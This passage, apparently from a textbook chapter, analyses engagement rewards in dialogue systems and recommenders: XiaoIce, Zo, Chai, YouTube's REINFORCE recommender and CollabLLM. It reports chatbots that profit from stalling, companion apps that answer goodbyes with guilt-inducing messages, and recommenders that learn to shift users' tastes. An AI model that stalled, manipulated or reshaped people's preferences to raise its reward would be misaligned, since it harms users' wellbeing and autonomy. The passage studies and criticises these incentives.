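Williams (2010) reports in *A case study of applying decision theory in the real world* that early "toy" systems confirmed the benefits of POMDPs for spoken dialogue. According to Young and colleagues, one benefit is that a single recognition error does less harm because evidence builds up over several turns.

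In the Stanhope call, NJFun chose "zoo" although the recogniser's output also contained "historic sites". A POMDP system could have given some probability to both. When the caller rejected the zoo, that probability would have shifted to historic sites, and the system would not have needed to start again with a list of activities. It could also have kept "Stanhope" from the first utterance as a likely location, if it had been trying to recognise locations.

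POMDP systems were hard to scale because they must assign a probability to every combination of goals a caller might have. In *The Hidden Information State Approach to Dialog Management*, Young, Schatzmann and colleagues addressed this by grouping states into partitions, and they used the method to build a tourist information system. In a guide like NJFun, all goals that involve finding a winery could share one partition until the caller mentioned a town, which would split it in two. The policy then used a compact summary of the beliefs rather than the full distribution. Partitions multiply quickly as a call goes on, so later versions merged the improbable ones back together.

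POMDP systems dealt with mishearing better than with Paek and Chickering's objections. A POMDP still makes the Markov assumption, as Paek and Chickering noted, and its designers still have to decide what belongs in the state. It also doesn't improve the reward. Even if a system tracked beliefs perfectly, rewarding it for correct searches would discourage tedious questions no more than NJFun's reward did.

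Larger models also needed more training dialogues. NJFun could train on 311 calls because it had so little to learn. Young and colleagues note that too few people were willing to help train a POMDP system, so developers went back to simulated users.

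## XiaoIce, a companion chatbot built to keep people talking

NJFun's designers set their callers' tasks, so they could check from the log whether a call had succeeded. People talk to a social chatbot because they are bored, lonely or curious, not to complete a set task, so its designers need another measure. Microsoft's XiaoIce team used the number of conversational turns.

XiaoIce ("Little Ice") launched in China in May 2014 with the persona of an 18-year-old girl. By July 2018 it had 660 million users in five countries. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2018) describe it in *The Design and Implementation of XiaoIce, an Empathetic Social Chatbot* as a companion with which people form long-term emotional connections. They measured its success mainly by the expected number of conversation turns per session.

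### Choosing a skill, then a reply

Zhou and colleagues described social chat as a Markov decision process with two levels. The system first picks a skill, such as general chat, playing songs or booking tickets, then uses that skill to pick replies until the skill's part of the conversation is over. The state includes the user's message, rewritten to make sense on its own, along with the context and labels for the user's mood, intentions and interests. Each turn counts as reward, so the best policy maximises the expected number of turns per session.

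In one published conversation, a user is nervous about singing in a company competition. XiaoIce begins with general chat, switches to a music skill to talk about the singer Ashin, plays one of his songs, and then offers to remind the user when concert tickets go on sale.

Engineers used the decision process to guide XiaoIce's design, but they did not train the system as a single policy. They built the upper level from triggers, some of them learned classifiers and others plain rules. For example, a photograph activated the image-commenting skill, and a very unhappy message could activate a comforting skill. The engineers wrote the policies of the task skills by hand. For general chat, the system retrieved up to 400 candidate replies from its databases, generated up to 20 more with a neural network, and ranked them. The team improved XiaoIce by trial and error, using A/B tests, which compare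 users given a new version with users who keep the old one. Zhou and colleagues leave joint training by reinforcement learning to future work, and say it would require a good model of what makes people want to converse.

The reward still influenced what the team built. One component looked for signs of boredom, such as "OK" or "go on", and changed the subject when it found them. In a month-long test, it added 0.5 turns per session to general chat. Zhou and colleagues illustrate the component with the singing conversation, in which the user says "Ah! Boring" and then "Okay, I am going to bed". The conversation moves to one of Ashin's songs, and the user sends nine more messages.

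### A point for every turn

Suppose a chatbot earns 1 point per turn, the discount factor is 0.9, and a user arrives with a problem. If the chatbot solves it in three turns and the user leaves, the return is 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71. If it never solves the problem and the user never leaves, the return is 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …, which adds up to 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10.

A designer could add a bonus for solving the problem. The bonus would arrive on the third turn, so it would count at 0.81 of its value. It would have to exceed 9 points before solving the problem gave a higher return than stalling, or 99 points with a discount factor of 0.99. In the travel example, a higher discount factor led the assistant to ask a useful question because the delayed reward was a correct booking. Here the delayed reward is more conversation, so a higher discount factor favours stalling.

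Real users do give up eventually. But without a bonus, stalling pays better as soon as the user stays for a fourth turn.

### Averaging over months

Zhou and colleagues anticipated this objection. They estimate turns per session from millions of users over one to six months, which they argue rules out many ways of gaming the measure. A bland reply such as "I don't understand, what do you mean?" can lengthen the current session, but few people come back to a chatbot that keeps saying it. A useful skill can shorten the session, since someone who asks about the weather leaves sooner once they have an answer, but they learn to trust the chatbot and return.

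This is a good argument for counting a user's total turns over several months, but a weaker one for counting turns per session. A chatbot that helps a user in three turns on 20 days of the month gets 60 turns in total and 3 per session. A chatbot that stalls a user for 15 turns, after which the user never returns, gets only 15 in total but also 15 per session. The stalling chatbot therefore scores higher on turns per session. Averaging over six months does not fix this, because a user who has left adds no more sessions to the average.

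The defence therefore depends on the other measure the team tracked, the number of active users. Zhou and colleagues define active users as subscribed users, so the figure may include people who no longer talk to XiaoIce. One measure can also change without the other. When the team tested a module for recognising and responding to feelings on the social network Weibo, the number of users rose from 0.5 million to 5.1 million in three months, with no significant change in turns per session.

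Across all platforms, the average session grew from 5 turns in the first version to 23 in the fourth. It stayed at 23 through the sixth version, while the number of users grew from 150 million to 660 million. Zhou and colleagues say new skills helped attract these users but shortened conversations, and better handling of feelings lengthened them enough to compensate. But XiaoIce was also expanding to new countries and platforms, so the growth in users does not show that useful skills brought people back.

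By comparison, conversations between people averaged 9 turns in the team's study. The longest text conversation with XiaoIce lasted 29 hours and 33 minutes and ran to 7,151 turns. Zhou and colleagues warn that users could become addicted or cut themselves off from other people. They set a 30-minute timeout to force breaks during very long conversations, and XiaoIce could suggest sleep to someone who started a long activity at 2 a.m. The team had to add these limits separately because the reward did not encourage the system to end conversations.

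### Long sessions and return visits to Zo

Microsoft also built Zo, an English-language chatbot based on XiaoIce's technology, which ran from late 2016 to early 2019. *Learning from a Generative AI Predecessor* (Brinkman and Grudin, 2024) analysed the complete logs of 2,000 Zo users. It found that the 10% of users with the longest average sessions had fewer sessions, and the 10% with the most sessions had shorter ones.

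The finding is only a correlation, but if long sessions do discourage people from returning, turns per session is a poor measure of long-term engagement. There are other possible explanations. Zo remembered almost nothing from earlier sessions, which may have disappointed people who had confided in it at length. Chance may also contribute, because an average over two sessions is more likely to be unusually high than an average over forty. A list of the highest averages will therefore tend to include many people with few sessions.

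Brinkman and Grudin also had judges sort users by their apparent motive. These are some of the groups, leaving out people who tried Zo briefly and lost interest:

| Apparent motive | Share of users | Sessions per user | Exchanges per session |
|---|---|---|---|
| Using skills, such as games | 11.9% | 3.3 | 7.5 |
| Conversation | 31.2% | 4.0 | 17.7 |
| Trolling | 16.1% | 4.7 | 18.9 |
| Friendship | 5.1% | 12.2 | 22.8 |
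| Romance | 2.1% | 10.2 | 40.4 |

People looking for friendship or romance had long and frequent sessions, so long sessions do not always go with fewer visits. The users most interested in skills had the fewest and shortest sessions. This is only weak evidence against the claim that skills bring people back, because many of Zo's skills were games, and the people who turned to them may have been those who did not much like talking to Zo.

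Trolls, who tried to make Zo say something offensive, had slightly more and slightly longer sessions than people who just wanted to chat. A reward based on the number of turns would therefore be slightly higher for a troll's visit than for a friendly one. Many users in the friendship group seemed to be young people who complained of bullying or of having no friends. Their frequent visits might mean that Zo helped them, or that they had nobody else to talk to.

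### Chai's experiments with engagement rewards

Chai Research runs an app whose chatbots play friends, mentors and fictional characters. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) reports the company's experiments with engagement rewards on its users. The researchers started with a 6-billion-parameter language model, small and old by present standards, that had been fine-tuned on novels. They trained a separate reward model on logged conversations to predict how users would react to a reply. For each message, the chatbot generated several candidate replies, four in the standard set-up, and sent the one with the highest predicted reward. This method left the chatbot's own parameters unchanged, and Irvine and colleagues called it a first step towards training with PPO.

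They compared three versions of the reward. The first predicted whether the user would continue the conversation, the second predicted whether the user would accept the reply without regenerating it, and the third predicted both together. They tested each version on a separate group of new users for 30 days, while another group used the chatbot without a reward model. The table gives percentage changes relative to the group without a reward model. Retention is the share of users active on day 30.

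| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Retention at day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user continues | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user does not regenerate the reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

Rewarding replies that kept users talking lengthened conversations the most but improved retention the least. Rewarding replies that users did not regenerate hardly lengthened conversations, but it improved retention by about twice as much. The retention figures have margins of error of about plus or minus 4.5 points, so the difference between these two rewards is probably real, but the further gain from combining them could be due to chance. The results support Zhou and colleagues' distinction between a long session and lasting use, and they are better evidence than Zo's logs because they come from an experiment.

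Irvine and colleagues also trained a reward model to predict which replies users would give the top rating of four stars. It had no clear effect on conversation length (+1.2%, with a margin of 2.5 points). About 84% of ratings were already four stars, so the model had little to learn from.

These experiments measured how much people used the app but did not test whether they were better off. Irvine and colleagues assumed that people who find a chatbot captivating will talk for longer and come back more often. That is plausible, but people also stay for other reasons.

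De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, tested how companion apps respond when users say goodbye. They had a language model chat with popular apps, including Chai, Replika and Character.ai, and then say it was leaving. In 37% of 1,200 farewells the app replied with a manipulative message, for example by making the user feel guilty or hinting that it had more to tell. In experiments with 3,300 American adults, such messages produced up to 14 times as much engagement after the goodbye. Anger and curiosity, rather than enjoyment, explained the effect. The messages also made people more inclined to abandon the app, so a company that measured retention might have reason to drop them.

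The audit shows that a reward for turns can favour replies that people resent. It is not evidence that training on engagement produced the apps' replies, because it does not show where they came from. A milder case appears in a XiaoIce conversation that Zhou and colleagues present as an example of empathy. A user waiting for a late train says good night, XiaoIce answers "But I am not sleepy yet", and the conversation goes on for more than 30 turns.

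### Does coming back mean that people benefit?

Retention, which OpenAI also tracks for ChatGPT, is harder to raise with tricks than session length, because people can leave a product that annoys or bores them. But it is an unreliable measure of benefit, since people may return out of dependence, whether or not the product does them good.

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) tested whether how much people want a chatbot can differ from how much they like it. They assigned 2,028 British adults to versions of a chatbot that were more or less relationship-seeking, meaning warm, personal and inclined to talk as if they had feelings. Participants talked with their version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. In the first session, they rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points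 more engaging on a 100-point scale than versions that avoided building a relationship. By the twentieth session, the difference was 4 points.

Attachment did not fade in the same way. Participants who used the relationship-seeking versions felt 6 points sadder on average when conversations ended, and were about 6 points more inclined to seek AI companionship in future. Their emotional and social health was no better. Across all versions, 23% of participants came to want the chatbot more while liking it less. The relationship-seeking versions led to about one extra case of this for every 23 people who used them.

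If such people acted on what they wanted, a retention measure would count them as successes. The trial did not test whether they would, because participants followed a schedule. In the same trial, 45% of participants came to both like and want the chatbot more, so for many people a return visit may well reflect enjoyment.

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial by MIT and OpenAI in which 981 people were asked to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of nine conditions, which combined text, a neutral voice or an emotionally engaging voice with personal, non-personal or open-ended conversation. People who spent more time with the chatbot ended up lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable, even after the researchers adjusted for their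 scores at the start.

However, Fang and colleagues did not randomise how much time people spent with the chatbot, so loneliness may have caused heavy use rather than the reverse. They also had no group without a chatbot, so the time of year could explain the slight fall in average loneliness over the four weeks.

The trial also gives some reason to doubt that a more engaging design must be more harmful. People with the engaging voice used ChatGPT the most, for 6.2 minutes a day compared with 4.4 for those using text. Yet when the researchers compared people with similar usage, those with the engaging voice were less lonely and less dependent. These advantages shrank among heavy users.

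*Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI and reached 439 of them again about a year later. People who had kept up intensive use reported lower wellbeing, mainly because they spent less time with other people in person. The associations were small, and 63% of the original group had dropped out. The researchers measured time with other people and wellbeing together in the second survey, and had not measured time with other people in the first, so they cannot tell which changed first. Still, they argue that companies should not make engagement the main goal of a companion chatbot, because heavy use can look like commercial success while displacing time with other people.

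Other studies found no harm, or some benefit. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes a 21-day trial in which 183 people either chatted daily with an AI companion or played word games. The companion had no overall effect on loneliness or relationships and was less habit-forming than the word games. *CoMPASS* (2026), a test of how chatbots respond to users who grow attached to them, cites work in which talking to a chatbot reduced loneliness about as much as human contact did. The effect may depend on who is using the chatbot and what it replaces.

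In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI use replaces human contact. They randomly assigned 625 ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day. Most used ChatGPT mainly for productivity, so the study did not test companionship. Loneliness fell by a tenth of a standard deviation more in the two-week group than in the one-day group, and the two-week group saw more people in person. Their emotional state and broader wellbeing did not change significantly.

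Some participants said they had asked friends, relatives or colleagues questions they would normally have asked an AI. A chatbot's useful skills may therefore have a social downside, even when they deserve the user's trust, because they can replace conversations with other people. The chatbot's logs would not show these lost conversations, since they record only the questions people ask the chatbot.

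## YouTube's recommender, a policy gradient trained on logged clicks

Unlike XiaoIce's team, engineers at YouTube used a policy gradient to optimise cumulative reward, although their system recommended videos instead of holding conversations. Recommendation was the first kind of interaction with people in which policy gradients ran at very large scale. As in dialogue, the system offers something, the person reacts, and the reaction affects what the system should offer next.

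*Top-K Off-Policy Correction for a REINFORCE Recommender System* (Chen, Beutel and colleagues, 2018) describes YouTube's recommender. The state was a summary of the user's history, which a neural network updated as the user watched videos. An action was a video from a catalogue of millions. The reward depended on what the user did, and was zero if the user did not click the video. The return added up rewards over the next 4 to 10 hours. The system was one of many that proposed videos, and a separate model ranked the proposals before users saw them.

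REINFORCE, the simplest policy gradient method, assumes that the policy being trained produced the data. Chen and colleagues had enormous logs of real viewing, but older versions of the policy and other recommenders had picked the videos. NJFun had collected varied data by choosing at random between two sensible actions, but choosing at random from millions of videos would have given people inappropriate recommendations. Chen and colleagues also did not think they could simulate viewers realistically.

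### Correcting for who chose the videos

Suppose an old policy showed video A to 900 viewers and video B to 100. A earns an average reward of 1 and B earns 2, so the logs contain a total reward of 900 for A and 200 for B. A policy gradient that treats these logs as if they came from the policy being trained ends up showing A 82% of the time, although B earns twice the reward per view. Chen and colleagues show that, in general, without a correction, the learned probability of each item is proportional to its reward multiplied by how often the old policy chose it.

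Off-policy correction multiplies each logged result by an *importance weight*, π(a | s) / β(a | s), where π is the new policy and β the old one. If the new policy currently shows A and B equally often, the weight is 0.5/0.9 ≈ 0.56 for A and 0.5/0.1 = 5 for B. The weighted totals are 500 for A and 1,000 for B, which is what 1,000 viewers would have produced under the new policy, so training now moves towards B.

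In a simulation with ten items worth 1 to 10 points, Chen and colleagues set the old policy to show the worst items most often. The corrected learner settled on the best item, whereas the uncorrected learner favoured mid-value items and, by their formula, would show the best one less than 5% of the time.

Importance weights make training noisy when the new policy favours a video that the old policy rarely showed. If the old policy showed video C once in 1,000 times and the new policy would show it half the time, the weight is 500. If the only logged viewer fell asleep and left C playing for an hour, training would treat that hour as if 500 people had watched. Chen and colleagues therefore capped the weights at e³, or about 20. The cap reduces the noise but introduces a bias, because if C is excellent, it gets only a twenty-fifth of the credit it should. When they raised the cap to e⁵, or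 about 148, viewing time fell by 0.52%.

The return from a video depends on what the system recommends afterwards, so an exact correction would also multiply in the ratios for all the later recommendations, which would make it noisier still. If each of ten ratios is 2, the product is 1,024. Chen and colleagues kept only the ratio for the current recommendation, so the return they credited to a video partly reflected what older recommenders had shown next. They also had to estimate β with a second output of the network, because YouTube could not log the probabilities that its many recommenders had used.

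Matveev, Baikalov and colleagues (2026), in *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval*, keep several of the later ratios instead of dropping them all. They trained a music recommender on a large public log, with a reward of 1 for a like plus up to 0.1 depending on how much of the track the person played. Keeping more ratios raised the estimated return, and the system also did better than models trained to predict the next track. These results are estimates from logs and a model of listeners' reactions, so the method still needs testing with real listeners.

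### Choosing a whole page

YouTube shows a page of videos, and a policy that puts all its probability on the single best video wastes the rest of the page. Chen and colleagues therefore trained on the chance that a video appears at least once in K draws from the policy, which is 1 − (1 − π)ᴷ. This adds a second multiplier to each update:

K(1 − π)ᴷ⁻¹

With K = 16, a video with a probability near zero gets a multiplier of almost 16. At a probability of 0.2, the video has a 97% chance of appearing on the page and the multiplier is 0.56. At 0.5, the multiplier is nearly zero. Training therefore stops promoting a good video once it is almost certain to appear, which leaves probability for other good videos. The derivation assumes that a user interacts with at most one video on a page and that a video's return does not depend on the other videos shown with it.

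The team tested the changes on live traffic:

| Change | Time spent watching | Number of videos watched |
|---|---|---|
| Training on exploratory data from 5% of users | +0.07% | – |
| Adding the off-policy correction | No significant change | +0.53% |
| Adding the correction for a whole page | +0.85% | −0.16% |
| Raising the cap on weights from e³ to e⁵ | −0.52% | – |

The team tested each improvement against a system that already included the earlier ones, so, as *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes, the gains cannot be summed.

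The off-policy correction nearly tripled the share of proposals from outside the most frequently proposed videos. Chen and colleagues took the 0.53% rise in videos watched as a sign that people enjoyed themselves more. But total watch time did not change significantly, so people may just have stopped more videos partway through.

The tests are good evidence that correcting the logs helps, but not that a long horizon does, because the old and new versions in each test used the same reward. A horizon of 4 to 10 hours also leaves out anything that happens later, such as a viewer regretting a late night and staying away for a week.

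### Benefits that take weeks to appear

In the exploration test, the system sampled some videos from its policy instead of always showing the most probable ones. Sampling alone did not significantly change watching time, and the small gain in the table came only when the team also trained on the resulting data. An ordinary A/B test can miss other benefits of exploration. If the test group discovers a good new video, the recommender can also show it to the control group, which shrinks the difference between the groups.

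Su, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Long-Term Value of Exploration*, avoided this by dividing the videos as well as the users. They ran their experiments on a short-video platform with billions of users. The test group had slots reserved for new and little-watched videos, and its videos could not reach the control group. They then counted how many videos became popular without further help from those slots. The number with more than 100 positive interactions in a week rose by 119%, and the number with more than 10 million in three months rose by 54%.

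To test whether a larger supply of popular videos benefits users, Su and colleagues hid a random part of the catalogue from some users for four weeks. The number of satisfied daily users fell, and the loss grew over time. The researchers conclude that exploration helps users in the long run by enlarging the catalogue. The experiment does not fully support this conclusion, because it removed videos at random, while exploration adds new and obscure ones.

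A third experiment supports the conclusion more directly. For six weeks, the system ranked videos by a random draw around each predicted score, with a wider spread where the prediction was less certain. The number of daily users predicted to be satisfied by a model trained on surveys rose steadily, and the number of topics people responded well to rose by 1.25%. *Beyond Item Dissimilarities*, a paper on YouTube from the following year, also treats exploration as closely tied to users' long-term experience.

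Spotify worked on rewarding the delayed outcome itself. *Optimizing Audio Recommendations for the Long-Term* (Maystre, Russo and Zhao, 2023) describes a podcast recommender that optimises listening over months, and reports much better long-term results in A/B tests. But a reward that arrives after two months is no use in deciding what to recommend tomorrow. *Impatient Bandits* (2023) addresses this by estimating the eventual outcome from the behaviour seen so far, which predicts it better as time passes. For example, the reward might be the number of days on which a listener returns to a show over eight weeks. If many listeners come back four times in the first week, the system can raise its estimate for the show at once and refine it every day.

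According to *Impatient Bandits* (2025), A/B tests showed large benefits, and Spotify now uses the idea as a core part of its recommender. The estimates depend on new shows following the patterns of old ones, so a show that starts slowly but builds a loyal audience could be underrated if few earlier shows did the same.

Since the YouTube system and the first Spotify papers, work on exploration has turned to language models. *User Feedback Alignment for LLM-powered Exploration in Large-scale Recommendation Systems* (2025) points out that earlier exploration models learned from moves between interests that were already in the logs, so they were still partly limited to what previous recommenders had shown. A language model can suggest a new topic from general knowledge. In *LLM-Based User Personas for Recommendations at Scale*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) have a language model describe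 each user's interests in words and propose related new ones, and a conventional recommender then finds matching videos. In live tests on a large video platform, both satisfaction and exploration rose.

### Why a long horizon can reward changing people's tastes

A booking assistant can find out where a traveller wants to go. A recommender can find out what people like, but it can also change it. The argument that training on return rewards such changes has five premises:

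1. What people watch affects what they later want to watch.
2. Some tastes bring in more reward than others, for example because the platform has more videos to suit them.
3. The reward at each step reflects the user's tastes at that step and includes no charge for changing them.
4. The horizon is long enough for the later gains to repay the cost of the change.
5. Training is able to find a policy that produces the change.

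If all five are true, training leads to a policy that changes people's tastes, whether or not anyone intended it. This happens even if the designers didn't list tastes among the features of the state. Tastes are part of the true state because they affect both the reward and what the user does next, and the system's actions influence them.

Suppose that recommending videos that match a user's current tastes yields a reward of 0.6 per step. The system could instead spend two steps recommending videos that yield only 0.3 each but change the user's tastes so that every later step yields 0.9.

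| Steps counted | Return from serving present tastes | Return from shifting tastes |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.2 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| 10 | 6.0 | 7.8 |

Shifting yields less cumulative reward than not shifting over two steps, the same over four and clearly more over ten. If the interaction has no fixed end, shifting yields more whenever the discount factor is above about 0.71.

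Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, tested the argument on simulated users. The users' tastes drifted towards whatever they expected to be easy to satisfy, a rule adapted from economics. In some regions of taste the users also chose more predictably, which allowed a recommender to earn more. The researchers trained one recommender on immediate engagement and another on engagement over the whole interaction. They then scored the chosen items by the users' current tastes, by their initial tastes, and by the tastes they would have developed with random recommendations:

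| Recommender | Current tastes | Initial tastes | Tastes under random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-horizon, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-horizon recommender got the most engagement and shifted users' tastes into one narrow region. Judged by their initial tastes, their eventual choices had slightly negative value. Myopic training caused a milder shift in the same direction.

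The researchers added the other two scores to the reward of the recommender in the last row. Users' tastes then stayed much closer to where they had started, but engagement fell by about 30%, to below the myopic level. The high scores in that row show that training can keep tastes near a chosen standard, but they aren't evidence that the standard is right, because the recommender was trained on those same scores. Carroll and colleagues also acknowledge that they designed the simulation so that shifting tastes would increase the reward, and that real settings may differ.

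### Short horizons are not a reliable fix

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) shows that the obvious remedy, setting the discount factor to 0, can fail. In the paper's test, one action raised the immediate reward by half a point but lowered the reward at the next step by a full point. A myopic learner should always take that action, and the learner did so with ordinary policy gradient training.

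The next experiment added population-based training, which runs many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Many learners now gave up the immediate half point, although their discount factor was still 0, because selection favoured learners whose actions happened to lead to better rewards later. Q-learning, which estimates Q-values directly, sometimes produced the same behaviour without selection, because the learner's policy made its current action correlate with its previous one.

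Giving up half a point now for a better future is harmless in this toy problem, but a recommender could gain in the same way by making its users easier to predict. Krueger and colleagues built a small news simulation in which seeing an article increased a user's interest in its topic, and users gradually left if the top article did not suit them. Adding selection made the recommender more accurate sooner, but it also changed users' interests faster and further. When learners of equal accuracy were compared, selection caused extra change only above 60% accuracy. The simulation assumed that recommendations change users, so it is evidence about training methods, not about people. Moving the learners between separate groups of users had worked in the simpler tests but did not help here.

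A company that A/B tests versions of a recommender and keeps the one with the best engagement after a month may introduce a month-long horizon, even when each version trains only on immediate clicks.

A short horizon can also cause harm that a longer one would prevent. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of clickbait, which gets a click now but reduces users' trust later. A myopic recommender keeps serving it, while one with a longer horizon can learn to stop. According to the paper, avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for trying longer horizons.

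### Which tastes should count

The same paper extends the Markov decision process so that the reward function can change. Each state includes the person's outlook, meaning their preferences, beliefs and moods, and the system's actions can alter it. In the main example, Bob does not want to see conspiracy theories. If the system shows him one, he rates it −100 but becomes a conspiracy theorist, and from then on he rates each one +100. If the system maximises the total of the ratings Bob gives at the time, its best policy is to convert him whenever the horizon is longer than two steps.

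Carroll and colleagues prove a general version for cases with two outlooks where the change can't be reversed. If the best long-run average reward is higher after the change than without it, the change is always optimal over a long enough horizon. The earlier example meets this condition, since the reward is 0.9 a step after the shift and 0.6 before it.

The fact that the system produced Bob's later views is not enough to show that his original views should count, because the numbers would be the same if the system had introduced him to jazz. In the example with ten steps, suppose that the user's old tastes would rate the new videos at 0.3 each, and that the new tastes would rate the old videos at 0.3 each. By the old tastes, ten old videos are worth 6.0 and ten new ones 3.0. By the new tastes, the old ones are worth 3.0 and the new ones 9.0. The mathematics provides no neutral way to choose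 between these two evaluations.

Carroll and colleagues compared eight possible rules and found a problem with each:

| Which tastes judge the outcome | Problem |
|---|---|
| The user's tastes at each moment | Rewards shifts that make later rewards larger |
| The user's tastes at the end | Rewards any influence that wins approval in hindsight |
| The user's tastes at the start | Can hold people to views they would have outgrown |
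| The tastes the user would have had without the system | Gives up on helping people do better than that |
| Current tastes, with a ban on all influence | Often leaves doing nothing as the only option |
| Current tastes, counting only immediate reward | Still allows clickbait |
| One set of tastes that the designers consider correct | Designers must decide which tastes are correct |
| All tastes the user could acquire, none of which may rate the result below having no system | Often leaves doing nothing as the only option |

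Recommenders trained on cumulative clicks roughly follow the rule in the first row, because each click expresses the user's tastes at the time. Carroll and colleagues still think acceptable systems are possible, since people help friends whose preferences change without first settling in theory which preferences should count. That seems reasonable for a tutor or a music service whose purpose the user has accepted, but it is less reassuring when a company earns money from one of the answers.

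### How much of this happens on real platforms

There is little evidence on how far recommenders manipulate preferences in practice. In 2022, Carroll and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet measured this, and their own results come from simulated users. Chen and colleagues' live tests measured viewing, which can also rise when a system finds better videos for people's existing tastes.

The premise about long horizons may also fail for many deployed systems. YouTube's reward covered only a few hours. Matveev and colleagues argue that more recent recommenders that learn from their own recommendations, such as OneRec, mainly learn to match an existing ranking model instead of maximising long-term reward. Spotify's podcast recommender fits the premise better because its horizon is months long. Better long-term results also don't have to mean narrower tastes. Su and colleagues found that exploration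 increased both satisfaction and the number of topics people liked.

Standard A/B tests are a poor way to settle the matter. *Algorithm Adaptation Bias in Recommendation System Online Experiments* (2025) explains that a small test group uses a platform where the old system still shapes what is popular and what creators produce. The test results can therefore differ from what would happen if everyone had the new system.

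A field experiment provides some of the best evidence that a brief change in recommendations can have lasting effects. Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, studied a large short-video platform's campaign to encourage users to sleep. Between 1 and 5 a.m., the platform promoted videos in which celebrities urged viewers to rest. Late-night use by the randomly chosen test group rose by 14.75% and total use by 2.18%, and use stayed higher for weeks after the campaign ended.

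Luo and colleagues argue that the campaign uncovered an existing taste for celebrity videos that the recommender had missed, rather than changing what users liked. In their account, people responded to the reminders, and the recommender learned from those responses and kept showing them related videos. This fits the platform's logs, which show more related content after the campaign, but several weeks of celebrity videos could also have strengthened the taste. Telling the two explanations apart would require measuring users' tastes independently of their reactions to the feed, for example by surveying them before and after the campaign.

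## CollabLLM, an assistant rewarded for how the conversation ends

Optimising over a long horizon can lead a recommender to change what people like, but it can also lead an assistant to find out what they want. People often begin with a vague request, and an assistant that guesses may write a long answer to the wrong question. In *CollabLLM*, Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to ask questions more often by scoring each reply on how the conversation went afterwards.

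### Why assistants rarely ask

Wu and colleagues gave two ordinary models both clear and ambiguous questions about short stories. When a question was ambiguous, GPT-4o asked what the user meant 15% of the time. Llama-3.1-8B, the smaller model on which they built CollabLLM, did so 16% of the time.

Training on single replies helps to explain this. As in the earlier choice between asking and answering, a rater who sees only the question can't see what the user's answer would make possible. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Optimizing Multi-turn Student Outcomes with LLM Tutors* points out a similar problem in teaching, where a tutor trained one turn at a time may give away the answer instead of guiding the student towards it.

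Automatic rewards can discourage questions even more. Developers often train models on maths problems with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. A clarifying question always earns 0, while a guess might earn 1. In *ICPO*, Wang, Mu and colleagues (2026) trained two models this way and found that they became more likely to answer immediately when a problem lacked necessary information.

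To fix this, they changed the reward for single replies. They had another model make some of the problems unsolvable by deleting one or two conditions, and gave a reward of 1 for any reply to those problems that did not attempt an answer. They tested the trained models in simulated conversations where the user supplied the conditions of a maths problem bit by bit. The larger model's final accuracy was 35.4% before either kind of training, 47.2% after ordinary training and 55.4% after training with the new reward. Ordinary training still helped overall, probably because better maths outweighed the hasty answers. The paper's headline improvement of 75% matches the average gain over the untrained models. The average gain over ordinary training was about 22%.

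This reward has two weaknesses. A refusal earns as much as a good question, and the designers must know in advance which prompts are incomplete. Basing the reward on later turns could avoid both, because a question would then be rewarded for what the user's answer leads to.

### Simulating what happens next

The goal of each CollabLLM training conversation is a target article, a working program or the solution to a maths problem. GPT-4o-mini simulates the user and is given the goal, but the assistant is not. The simulator is instructed to begin with vague or incomplete requests, minimise its effort and occasionally make mistakes.

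To score a candidate reply, the training procedure lets the simulator respond and the assistant continue for a few turns. It does this three times from the same point, because the conversation can develop differently each time. It then scores each version of the conversation and averages the results:

Score = task success − min(λ × tokens, 1) + interactivity

Task success measures how well the final article, program or answer matches the goal. The middle term is a penalty of λ for each token the user has to read or write. For code and maths, λ is 0.0005, so the penalty reaches its maximum of 1 at 2,000 tokens. Interactivity is a score between 0 and 1 given by a language model acting as a judge.

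Suppose a user asks for a program without giving all the requirements. With made-up figures, the scores might look like this:

| Candidate reply | Simulated future | Task success | Tokens | Interactivity | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask about the requirements | 1 | 1 | 600 | 0.8 | 1.5 |
| | 2 | 1 | 800 | 0.8 | 1.4 |
| | 3 | 0 | 1,000 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| Write the program at once | 1 | 0 | 1,000 | 0.4 | −0.1 |
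| | 2 | 1 | 800 | 0.5 | 1.1 |
| | 3 | 0 | 1,200 | 0.3 | −0.3 |

Asking averages 1.03 and writing the program at once averages 0.23, so training favours the question.

Interactivity can add as much to the score as task success. The researchers' rubric gives its top mark to an assistant that "asks all relevant questions", so a question can earn reward directly as well as by improving the program. Without the interactivity marks, asking would still score higher in this example, by 0.27 to −0.17, but the gap would be about half as large.

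### An estimate of the Q-value

If the only reward is a score at the end of the conversation, and there is no discounting, the Q-value of a reply is simply the expected score:

Q(s, a) = E[ score of the whole conversation | transcript s, reply a ]

Averaging over simulated futures estimates this expectation. CollabLLM's estimate is rough for several reasons.

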